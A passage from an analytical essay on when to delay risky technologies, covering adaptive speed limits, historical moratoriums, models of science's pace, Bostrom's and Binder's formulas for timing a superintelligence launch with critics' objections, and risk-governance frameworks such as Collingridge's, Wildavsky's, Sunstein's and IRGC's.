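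The regulator can respond with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the firm may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. For instance, a regulator might plan to allow 10,000 units of a new machine in the first year and 50,000 in the second, but keep the cap at 10,000 if serious faults appeared during the first year.

The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under this cap, society does at least as well, on average, as it would under the regulator's direct control, whatever the firm knows. If the firm scales up to the cap each year, the outcome is what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops at 6,000 machines, it presumably has some evidence that going further isn't worth the risk. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is,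 society would want it to stop too. No other rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

The proof fails if the firm holds back for reasons of its own. It might want to keep prices high, or fear blame for an accident more than society fears the accident. Then the firm's caution is weak evidence of danger, and the public loses some of the benefits. Korzekwa's doubt about whether Pfizer and Moderna had much to gain from selling vaccines sooner suggests such firms are not unusual.

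An adaptive speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will still want to follow it later. A fixed ten-year ban is not, because the regulator would want to lift it if strong evidence of safety arrived in the third year, and firms that expected this might prepare for it or lobby for it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if there are finitely many levels of the technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the guarantee. However, they assume that the regulator's goals stay the same, whereas the whaling moratorium outlasted the scientific review that was meant to decide its future.

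A regulator needs estimates of the benefits, the possible harm, and how much people will learn from another year or another thousand machines to calculate the cap, because the theorems don't provide a number. It must also be able to see how far each firm has scaled up and stop any firm that exceeds the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

An extension of the model allows the technology to become safer over time, as well as better understood. It assumes that a dangerous technology becomes safe at some yearly rate, because governments pass laws or engineers invent safeguards. This is close to the claim that governance will improve during a delay. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, the technology has about a 39 per cent chance of becoming safe within ten years. At 1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. The patchy record of past moratoriums suggests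 that the rate is sometimes close to zero when nobody has the job of raising it.

The extension also assumes that wider use never makes harms easier to control. That may be wrong when use is low, because regulators may need some experience with a technology to learn how to regulate it, as aviation regulators did. If institutions improve fastest when a technology is in limited use, there is a case for allowing some use early but keeping it limited, rather than waiting.

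### How people learned about past technologies

Few past technologies fit only one kind of learning.

| Technology | How people discovered the harm, or its absence | Would faster adoption have taught them sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Experiments in sealed laboratories | No, nobody needed to use it outside |
| PCBs | Sick workers and laboratory rats, then wildlife | Only about how far they spread |
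| CFCs | Chemical theory, and measurements of gas already in the air | Partly |
| Asbestos | Sick workers, 10 to 40 years after exposure | Hardly |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Scattered cases of nerve disease within weeks | Yes |

Recombinant DNA is the clearest case of learning about a technology's risks without wide use, but scientists learned from experiments they ran after the pause, not from the passage of time. With asbestos, people learned much less over decades than they could have, because the authorities were slow to follow up the early reports. A regulator who delays a technology without funding research shouldn't expect the perceived probability of disaster to fall as it does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

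The swine flu vaccine fits Gans's model best, because the harm appeared quickly and officials could stop the programme. Asbestos fits it badly, even though people learned about the harm from use. A few thousand factory workers were enough to reveal the danger, and exposing more people would not have made the disease appear sooner. If a harm takes 20 years to appear and use doubles every five years, use will have grown 16-fold by the time the first users fall ill. Slow growth is valuable for harms like this, even though people learn about them through use.

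Thalidomide shows that one country can wait while another learns by doing. While Frances Kelsey was asking for more data, doctors abroad were tracing birth defects to the drug. American families benefited from that evidence without providing it. If every country had waited, none would have had it. Solar geoengineering poses the same problem, because its large-scale effects may show up only in large tests.

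Past technologies also differ in how easily societies could stop using them. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) contrasts CFCs and leaded petrol, which governments managed to push industries to replace, with petrol cars and the light-water reactor. People had known for decades that petrol cars polluted more than electric ones, but began switching in large numbers only recently. The light-water reactor prevailed because the US Navy had developed it for submarines. Other designs fell behind, including the heavy-water reactor, which was probably safer.

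But a society that can stop using a technology can't necessarily undo the harm, as both CFCs and leaded petrol showed. Gans's reversible case assumes that harm ends when use ends, so it describes neither technology well.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied harms of this sort, which depend on the total amount of a substance people have used. They asked whether people should use less of it now if they expect scientists to learn more about it later. People who expect to learn more can use more now, because they can cut back if scientists find that the substance is more dangerous than expected. But if scientists find that it is safer, people will use a lot more, and any remaining danger will then apply to everything they have used so far, which is a reason to keep early use low.

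Which reason is stronger depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value in Jones's model. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning justifies using less now only if γ is below 1. Economists often assume that γ is 1 or more. If it is 2, for example, expecting better science is a reason to use somewhat more of the substance now.

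## Weighing deaths from waiting against the risk of catastrophe

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people survive the disaster and live with the damage. A technology that could kill most or all of humanity needs a different comparison. Delaying it may lower the chance of catastrophe, but people go on dying from causes the technology might have removed. The background hazard is the yearly risk of death or catastrophe that continues during the delay. The fifth claim requires that waiting do more good than harm, which depends on how the risk from the technology compares with the background hazard.

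### Should science go faster?

Clancy makes this comparison for science as a whole, asking whether a philanthropist should pay to speed it up, given that biology may soon let terrorists design viruses deadlier than any in nature. In the model, that ability arrives at some date and raises everyone's yearly chance of dying by an amount *d*. Pausing science for a year would postpone this dangerous period by a year, but people would lose a year's progress in income and health.

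A simplified version involves one family. A child is born just as the dangerous period begins and will later have a child of their own. An extra year of danger gives the first child a chance *d* of dying, in which case the grandchild is never born either, so the expected cost is 2*d* lifetimes. A year of science helps only the grandchild, because useful inventions spread slowly, whereas a virus crosses borders at once. If science improves the grandchild's life by a fraction *x* through income and *y* through health, it is worth having when

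2d < x + y.

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25 per cent. In the model, a 1 per cent rise in income makes a year of life 0.5 per cent better, so *x* is 0.125 per cent. Life expectancy has been rising by about four months a year. Clancy credits science with 56 per cent of that rise, which makes *y* about 0.26 per cent. The break-even value of *d* is half the sum of *x* and *y*, or about 0.19 per cent.

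In the full model, which covers everyone alive and their descendants, the break-even annual death rate is roughly 0.15 per cent. Covid killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population in 2021. On these figures, the new viruses would have to kill about 1.5 times that share in an average year for their death toll alone to justify pausing science.

### Forecasts that differ by a factor of 140

Clancy bases the estimate of the danger on a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The participants were superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and domain experts, including 14 in biosecurity. The two groups debated and revised their forecasts, but the forecasts still differed widely.

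| Added by the dangerous period | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| The same risk as covid years like 2021 | One every 48 years | One every 2.5 years |
| Yearly risk of human extinction | About 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

The experts' estimate is higher than the superforecasters' by a factor of about 20 for deaths and, before rounding, 140 for extinction. The gap in deaths doesn't change the answer, because even the experts' figure is only a quarter of the break-even level, but the gap in extinction risk does. With the experts' figure, in one version of the model, slowing science is better if the future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. Anyone who expects humanity to last another thousand years in reasonable comfort would want to slow down. By simple proportion, the threshold would be around 14,000 years with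 the superforecasters' figure.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. That is defensible, but their record comes from questions settled within a year or so, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. There were few experts, and people who choose to work on a danger may overrate it. Evidence probably won't settle the disagreement soon, so a decision about the speed of science has to allow for either group being right.

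Pausing all of science would also give up more benefits than almost any other delay. If a narrower pause on dangerous biology postponed the same danger but gave up only a tenth of the benefits, the break-even would fall to about 0.015 per cent. That is below the experts' forecast of deaths but above the superforecasters', so the choice would depend on which forecast one believed, even without counting extinction. Von Neumann, however, doubted that anyone could separate the dangerous part of a science from the rest.

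### Growth that shortens the dangerous period

In two growth models that Clancy also summarises, people can reduce the danger by spending on safety. In Jones's *Life and Growth*, inventors can work either on ordinary goods or on ways of saving lives. Because richer people value survival more, inventors gradually turn to saving lives, and growth slows. Growth does no harm in this model except by competing with safety for inventors' time.

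Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) applies the idea to human extinction. Growth can be harmful here because a larger economy creates more danger each year if nothing else changes, but a richer society also spends more on protection. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may now be advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but still too poor to spend heavily on preventing their use. Faster growth would make this period shorter but each year of it more dangerous.

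Suppose a dangerous period lasts 100 years, with a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, for a total risk of about 9.5 per cent. If growth were twice as fast, the period might last 50 years. The total risk would then fall to about 7 per cent if the yearly risk were 0.15 per cent, but rise to about 12 per cent if it were 0.25 per cent. Faster growth reduces the total risk only if it raises the yearly risk by a smaller factor than it shortens the period.

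The tournament gives this picture weak support. The domain experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered virus killing more than 1 per cent of humanity is 0.35 per cent between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05 per cent after that. But the argument also depends on wealth being what ends the danger. If a treaty or a competent agency would end it, and diplomats take 30 years to agree on one however rich their countries are, faster growth only makes those 30 years more dangerous.

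### A threshold of 97 per cent

One argument against delay comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers AI that far exceeds human abilities and could either kill everyone or cure ageing. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive.

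Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for about 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

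(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, Bostrom's threshold would be 33 per cent. The threshold also falls sharply if people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years today and the 40-year life about 18, so the threshold is about 44 per cent. When a reader objected that the 1,400 looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it more or less was, and said he used it to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk.

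Extra life justifies more risk than extra wealth does. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones analyses how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, people should tolerate much more risk if the AI also lowers mortality. Jones's earlier formula for utility shows why. With γ at 2 and ū at 5, a person who consumes one unit a year has a utility of 4, and even unlimited wealth could raise it only to 5. They should therefore accept at most a 20 per cent chance of death in exchange for unlimited wealth. If they would also live twice as long, their total utility would be 10, compared with 4 now, and they should accept up to a 60 per cent chance.

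### A rule for how long to wait

Few advocates of delay have to choose between now and never. They want to launch later, when it is safer. Let *P* be the chance that a launch causes the catastrophe, and suppose safety work reduces *P* at a rate *r* each year. Let *m* be the background hazard, and suppose that a successful launch brings it close to zero. The chance of coming through safely with a launch after *t* years is

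e^(−mt) × (1 − P).

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Waiting another year costs m(1 − P), because people may die during a year in which a launch would have succeeded. It gains rP, the launch risk that the year's work removes. The gain and the cost are equal when

P = m/(m + r),

so the best policy is to wait until *P* has fallen to that level. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derived this rule for the survival of humanity, and the formula in Bostrom's appendix reduces to it when mortality after a successful launch is close to zero.

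Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and the background hazard is 2.5 per cent. Under the rule, the launch should happen when the risk reaches 0.025/0.125, or 20 per cent, which takes ln(2.5)/0.1, or about 9 years. If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent, the risk must fall to about 1 per cent, which takes about 39 years. If the background hazard is 2.5 per cent but the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the threshold is 71 per cent. The starting risk is already below that, so the launch should happen at once.

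| Yearly fall in launch risk (r) | Wait if m is 2.5 per cent | Wait if m is 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | 170 years |
| 5 per cent | 8 years | 65 years |
| 10 per cent | 9 years | 39 years |
| 50 per cent | 5 years | 11 years |

All of these waits start from a launch risk of 50 per cent.

The rate *r* includes anything that makes a launch safer, from better engineering to better laws and inspectors. It therefore quantifies the third claim, that governance will improve by enough to matter, and the rule gives the threshold. At a launch risk of 50 per cent, any delay is worthwhile only if *r* is larger than *m*. At 10 per cent, *r* has to be more than nine times *m*, which means more than 22.5 per cent a year when *m* is 2.5 per cent, and more than 0.9 per cent a year when *m* is 0.1 per cent.

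If governance doesn't improve during a delay, as in some past moratoriums, and nothing else reduces the launch risk, *r* is zero and the rule implies launching immediately, even at a 99 per cent risk of extinction. This is hard to accept, and it follows because the simple rule gives no value to life before the launch. At a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average, which is surely worth something. Bostrom's longer version counts the years before the launch, and under it the best choice at a 99 per cent risk with no progress is never to launch.

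A different mistake is to expect progress that doesn't come. A government that believes *r* is 10 per cent when it is really zero will keep postponing the launch, because *P* stays above the threshold.

### Bostrom's timing tables

Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of launch risk and safety progress, with *m* at 2.5 per cent. These are some of the results.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 95% |
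|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years where this table has 31. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the misprint, and Bostrom's formula does give 31.)

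The recommended wait is longest when the risk is high and progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if there is almost none, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths. A 3 per cent discount rate lengthens many of the delays because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. For example, with an initial risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, it changes the recommendation from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Bostrom also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, which shortens the waits, and that people are averse to gambling with their lives, which lengthens them again.

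A launch can still be dangerous after a short recommended wait. In the version with risk aversion, if the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the recommended launch is after 8.4 years, when there is still a 21 per cent chance that everyone dies.

A further version of the model lets the rate of safety progress vary. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists but has not been released, they can test the system itself and use it in their research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 per cent for five years. If superintelligence is five years away and launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years once the system is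 ready. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this advice to develop superintelligence quickly and then delay its release.

This is a good argument for pausing late if the main problem is technical, but it is less convincing if the main problem is governance. Engineers can run more tests as soon as they have the finished system, but legislatures and inspectorates take years to build, and having the system doesn't make that much quicker. If safety depends on those institutions, work on them needs to start before the system is ready.

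Bostrom also models tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to leave the launch date open, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. The tests in the model are crude and can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, but they still help, provided the people in charge are willing to hold off launching when the system fails.

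### Whose deaths count as the background hazard

The waits of 9 years and 39 years differ because *m* measures different things, not because of any difference in the technology. Setting *m* at 2.5 per cent counts every death during the delay as the same kind of loss as a death in the catastrophe. The 0.1 per cent hazard is Binder's illustrative figure for the yearly risk that humanity dies out from other causes, such as engineered diseases. It excludes ordinary deaths because humanity survives them.

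Even for someone who counts only present lives, an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is probably too high. Bostrom gets it by dividing 1 by 40 years, which would be correct if everyone had the same chance of dying every year, but most deaths come late in life. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. With *m* at 0.8 per cent, a launch risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the simple rule gives a wait of about 19 years instead of 9. The true figure is a little lower because people alive today will be older by then, but using the lower death rate still roughly doubles the wait.

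The hazard also varies from person to person. On the same assumptions, someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying in the next year should want an immediate launch, even with a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone. A healthy young person can reasonably wait for decades. Bostrom argues that if policy gives extra weight to people who are badly off, the old and the sick will count for more, and the best launch date will be earlier.

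Binder points out that a government worried about being destroyed in a war will accept more risk than is good for humanity. If it puts its yearly chance of destruction at 1 per cent, it will accept a launch risk of about 9 per cent, compared with a threshold of 1 per cent for humanity as a whole. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could be harmful, because it might cut the launch risk just enough for such a government to go ahead. In the model, though, the government would have gone ahead at 9 per cent a few years later anyway, so the technique does harm only if somebody would have used those years to stop the government.

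Finally, the simple rule assumes that the technology removes nearly all of the background hazard. If some hazard *m₁* remains after a successful launch, Bostrom's formula becomes

P = (m − m₁)/(m + r).

If the technology would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, then with *r* at 10 per cent the acceptable launch risk drops from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent, and the wait needed to reach it from a starting risk of 50 per cent rises from 9 years to 20. Preventing one death in a hundred would still be a great achievement, but the acceptable risk of killing everyone for it is only 0.2 per cent. The case for hurrying despite a large risk of extinction therefore applies only to a technology that would nearly end death from disease and old age.

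These choices can make the same proposal look extreme or moderate. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. With *r* at 10 per cent and *m* at 2.5 per cent, the rule justifies this 14-year wait only if a launch in 2026 would have about an 81 per cent chance of killing everyone. With *m* at 0.1 per cent, a 4 per cent chance is enough.

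### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Most critics object to leaving out future generations. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but failed surgery kills only the patient, whereas human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

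Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it deserves some weight alongside other views and that working out what each one implies is useful. He also argued that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live thousands of years from now. His earlier work took the opposite perspective. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) as the source of the argument for giving extinction special weight. That paper found that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

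People may still give future generations some weight, and even a small weight makes a large difference. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. This result is the most damaging to Bostrom's case for short delays, because many parents without unusual ethical views would give up that much for their grandchildren.

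The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation counts years of life but not what people want. He argued that most people want their children to have good lives and would hate the world to end, even if it ended after their own deaths. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live longer, which favours an earlier launch, and that he had left the wish for humanity to continue for a separate analysis. That analysis doesn't exist yet, so the delays he calculated are best read as a lower limit for anyone who also cares about humanity continuing.

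Another reader pointed out that the go/no-go model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost everyone would find the second bargain monstrous, yet it leaves some people to carry on. Bostrom replied that he didn't mean the model to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, only that going ahead raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop. His reply defends the model as arithmetic, but it also means that the threshold is of very little use to a government deciding what to do.

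Several readers thought Bostrom had underrated other ways to save lives. Researchers might slow ageing without superintelligence, and then fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom accepts this and calculates that the best wait would be longer if mortality fell. He suggests that waiting 50 years might make sense if the rate of age-related decline were about to drop by 90 per cent, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He also makes an early launch look better than it should by assuming that everyone would share in the longer lives and by leaving out futures worse than death, such as permanent enslavement by whoever controls the AI.

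Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, raises many of the same objections and adds that nobody could refuse the launch of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Haggstrom thinks developers should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, a demanding condition, though weaker than requiring everyone to agree. Haggstrom also calls Bostrom's narrow focus a kind of deniability clause, because Bostrom's paper leans towards a policy while disclaiming it.

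Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own, and lists ways in which a pause could go wrong. For instance, an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. A temporary pause could also become permanent if each new group of people in charge is healthy enough to prefer waiting another decade.

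## Choosing between delay and other ways of governing under uncertainty

In Bostrom's model, the main decision is when to launch, but governments usually have more options. They can allow a technology for some uses and not others, pay for research on defences, make companies liable for damage or encourage a safer substitute. Risk researchers have argued for half a century about which to choose when nobody can predict the harm. Most would accept delay in some cases, but few treat it as the normal response to a poor record of governance.

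### Technologies that are cheap to correct

Collingridge thought people would always make mistakes about technology, so he wanted them to choose technologies that would let them find their mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. Genus and Stirling trace this view to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by exposing errors.

Collingridge's procedure begins with keeping several technical options open, so that society never depends on one. Planners then choose an option with a low control cost, which is the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. If they can't estimate it, they choose an option with low fixed costs, because they will lose less if they abandon it. They build in small units, expand gradually and keep looking for errors for as long as the technology is in use. Collingridge also wanted experts to argue openly on opposing sides. As one warning, he cited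 Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Flexibility can be expensive, but it can save money if a forecast proves wrong. Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new power. One large plant would cost $3 billion, while ten small ones would cost $350 million each, or $3.5 billion. If demand reaches only half the forecast, the region can stop after five small plants and spend $1.75 billion. The small plants are cheaper on average if the chance of such a shortfall is more than about 29 per cent. American utilities took the opposite approach in the 1960s, when they ordered reactors of about 1,000 megawatts before they had operated any half that size.

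Collingridge advised against decisions that people can't take in steps. For a technology that arrives all at once, such as an organism that nobody could recall after release, his advice amounts to delaying it indefinitely. He would introduce most other technologies on a small scale first.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them influence over more powerful interests. Gradual change is also a poor response to climate change, which calls for fast and widespread action. And Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology, such as large units and long lead times, wouldn't have warned anyone about the CFCs in cans of hairspray.

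### Learning from error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky trusted foresight even less. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he compared anticipation (preventing harm) with resilience (recovering from harm and learning from it). *Risk and Safety*, a later summary by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, argues that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience depends less on prediction and more on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisations that can deal with surprises.

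In practice, this means letting many people try a technology independently and on a small scale, watching for damage and responding to it. Society then uses the gains to build its general resources instead of defending itself against one imagined danger. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, explains that some experimenters will be harmed, but everyone else learns about the hazard. Central safety rules can prevent this learning by stopping the experiments.

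The evidence in *Risk and Safety* is mostly about wealth. The American death rate from pneumonia and influenza fell by 88 per cent over the twentieth century, and the rate from accidents fell by half. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite a calculation that a 15 per cent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Their claim that people in rich countries are healthier without exception is too strong, since Costa Ricans have often lived longer than Americans.

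These trends don't establish that resilience caused the improvement. Typhoid deaths in the United States fell from about 27 per 100,000 people a year at the start of the twentieth century to almost none by 1950, largely because cities filtered and chlorinated their water. Water treatment is a form of prevention, though cities had learned from earlier epidemics that they needed it.

Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if a small error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they couldn't recover from. A believer in resilience could therefore support delaying a technology that might destroy society's ability to recover. But recognising such a technology in advance takes the kind of foresight that Wildavsky thought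 people usually lack.

Trial and error also works poorly when the errors take decades to appear, as they did with asbestos.

### The risks that precaution creates

Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that the precautionary principle assumes regulation does not itself harm health. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalized this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arguing that every option carries risks. A country that stops building reactors may burn more coal, and a regulator who blocks a drug leaves some patients untreated. The strong form of the principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm, therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating.

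Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They fear losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they think most readily of recent and vivid events. After the September 11 attacks, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths.

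Sunstein instead proposes listing the risks of each option, including doing nothing and any substitute, then comparing the costs and benefits and checking how they are distributed. He makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, where it can make sense to guard against the worst case if doing so isn't too expensive and doesn't create comparable dangers. Delay could meet those conditions more easily for an organism with few uses than for a technology that could save millions of lives.

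The objection holds for the strong form, but the Rio version already specifies cost-effective measures. Vlek's *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks* presents an amended version by the risk analyst John Graham. Before acting, officials would consider the risks of the precaution itself and whether research on the hazard would be a better use of money. Vlek thinks supporters of precaution and of conventional risk analysis are moving closer together. With Graham's amendment, their main remaining disagreement would be how heavily to weigh an unknown harm.

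That is also the weak point of Sunstein's method. An analyst can usually estimate next year's lost sales or harvests, but may be unable to estimate damage that nobody has yet imagined. Leaving that damage out of the comparison has the same effect as assuming it is zero.

### The IRGC's steps and its list of failures

IRGC tries to prevent such omissions by asking what people know, what they fear and who should decide before anyone compares the options. Its framework has four main steps:

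1. **Pre-assessment.** Officials and the people affected define the problem and look for early warnings.
2. **Appraisal.** Scientists study the hazard and who is exposed to it, and social scientists study people's concerns.
3. **Characterisation and evaluation.** Officials judge whether the risk is mainly simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous, where ambiguous means that people disagree about what the evidence or their values imply. They then judge whether it is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable.
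4. **Management.** Officials choose a response, carry it out and monitor the results.

Officials can leave an acceptable risk alone. A tolerable risk, such as IRGC's example of nuclear power, is worth taking for the benefits if officials also reduce it. For an intolerable risk, IRGC recommends prohibition or substitution, so delay fits most naturally here. But IRGC doesn't treat uncertainty alone as intolerable. On synthetic biology, which designs new biological systems, it advised regulators not to simply prohibit every development whose effects are uncertain.

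North Sea herring is IRGC's best example of governance improving. Regulators ignored signs that the stock was low, and after it collapsed in 1975 they closed the fishery. When they reopened it in 1981, they monitored the fish more closely and worked with the industry. After new warnings in 1995, they quickly imposed quotas, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without another closure. This is encouraging, but these regulators had already seen one collapse, and regulators of a new technology have no such experience.

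IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010) lists 23 common failures, ten in understanding risks and thirteen in managing them. They include overreaction as well as neglect. The list helps test the claim that governance will improve during a delay, because time alone would fix very few of the failures. The examples in the table are IRGC's, but the judgements about delay are not.

| Failure | Example | Would delay help? |
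|---|---|---|
| Too little knowledge of the hazard | Mobile phones spread faster than research on their radio waves | Yes, if somebody pays for research |
| Biased information | Tobacco companies funded research that cast doubt on the harm from passive smoking | Not unless the funding changes |
| Conflicting goals | British officials tried to protect both public health and the meat industry from BSE | No |
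| Weak enforcement | Meat companies widely ignored a ban on certain cattle offal in food | Only if the government hires inspectors |
| Too little capacity | The US emergency agency was short of staff and money when Hurricane Katrina struck | Yes, if legislators provide the money |

The framework's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how much risk is intolerable, so two governments could follow every step and still reach opposite conclusions. IRGC also doesn't rank the 23 failures. It warns that consulting too many people can lead to inertia, which would be an unintended delay.

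### Responsible innovation

Practitioners of anticipatory governance try to involve people while a technology is still easy to change, and they explore several possible futures instead of predicting one. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes anticipatory governance as one of seven types of framework that leading organisations have proposed, none of which is mainly about delay. The others emphasise adapting quickly, equity, sustainability, coordination, international governance, and "soft law", meaning standards that governments can't directly enforce.

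In responsible innovation, a related approach that European research funders have promoted, researchers anticipate a project's possible effects, reflect on its purposes, discuss it with the public and then respond to what they have learned. They can change the pace of the work as well as its direction.

Britain's planned geoengineering balloon shows how this can lead to delay. The research council that funded the project made the launch depend on a review by an independent panel. The panel was satisfied about safety but wanted the team to do more to find out what the public thought. The council postponed the launch in 2011, and the project's leader cancelled it the next year, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. The launch would probably have gone ahead under a conventional safety review.

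Genus and Stirling argue that public discussion often has little effect because funders and companies have already made the important decisions. Institutions may then use responsible innovation to make it easier to introduce a technology they have already chosen. Responsible innovation also lacks a rule for deciding when objections are strong enough to stop a project, so a few determined opponents could have too much influence in one case and none in another.

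### Who should decide how fast technology changes?

Some scholars go further and argue that the public should decide the overall pace of innovation. A few companies, investors and military agencies now have most of the influence over it, while everyone else lives with the results. Governments already affect the pace through research grants, tax deductions and military spending, so voters could reasonably ask them to do so openly.

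Another reason is that regulators have less time to learn about each technology when many arrive at once. An agency with 50 reviewers can spend about five weeks of one person's time on each of 500 new products a year. If companies submit 2,000, it has little more than a week for each. The agency could hire more reviewers, but that wouldn't make a disease that takes 20 years to develop appear any sooner.

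A government could slow innovation without banning anything. For instance, it could let companies deduct development costs from their taxes only for technologies that a public process had prioritized. Investors could still fund other technologies, but without the deduction. Adaptive speed limits would control the use of a particular technology more directly.

Established industries might take over a process meant to give the public control over technology. Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development* that Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. Voters can also choose a harmful policy, and the people with most to gain from a new medicine may live in another country. The case for public control is still reasonable, especially when a technology affects people who never chose to use it. But it is a case for letting the public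 decide, and the public won't always choose delay. During a pandemic, for example, most people would probably want vaccines sooner.

### Speeding up protection

A government can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Sandberg's version is to influence when technologies arrive so that some reduce the risks of others.

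Sandberg begins with Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which says that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology could provide. If so, a ban can only postpone a dangerous technology, but the delay might last until a defence is ready. The conjecture has no deadline, so it is hard to test, and the abandoned weapons in Maas's survey don't refute it.

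The first step is to identify a technology that is likely to increase risk. The next is to look for another technology that would make it safer, defend people against it or provide the same benefits. Funders then speed up the protective technology, and governments slow the dangerous one where they can.

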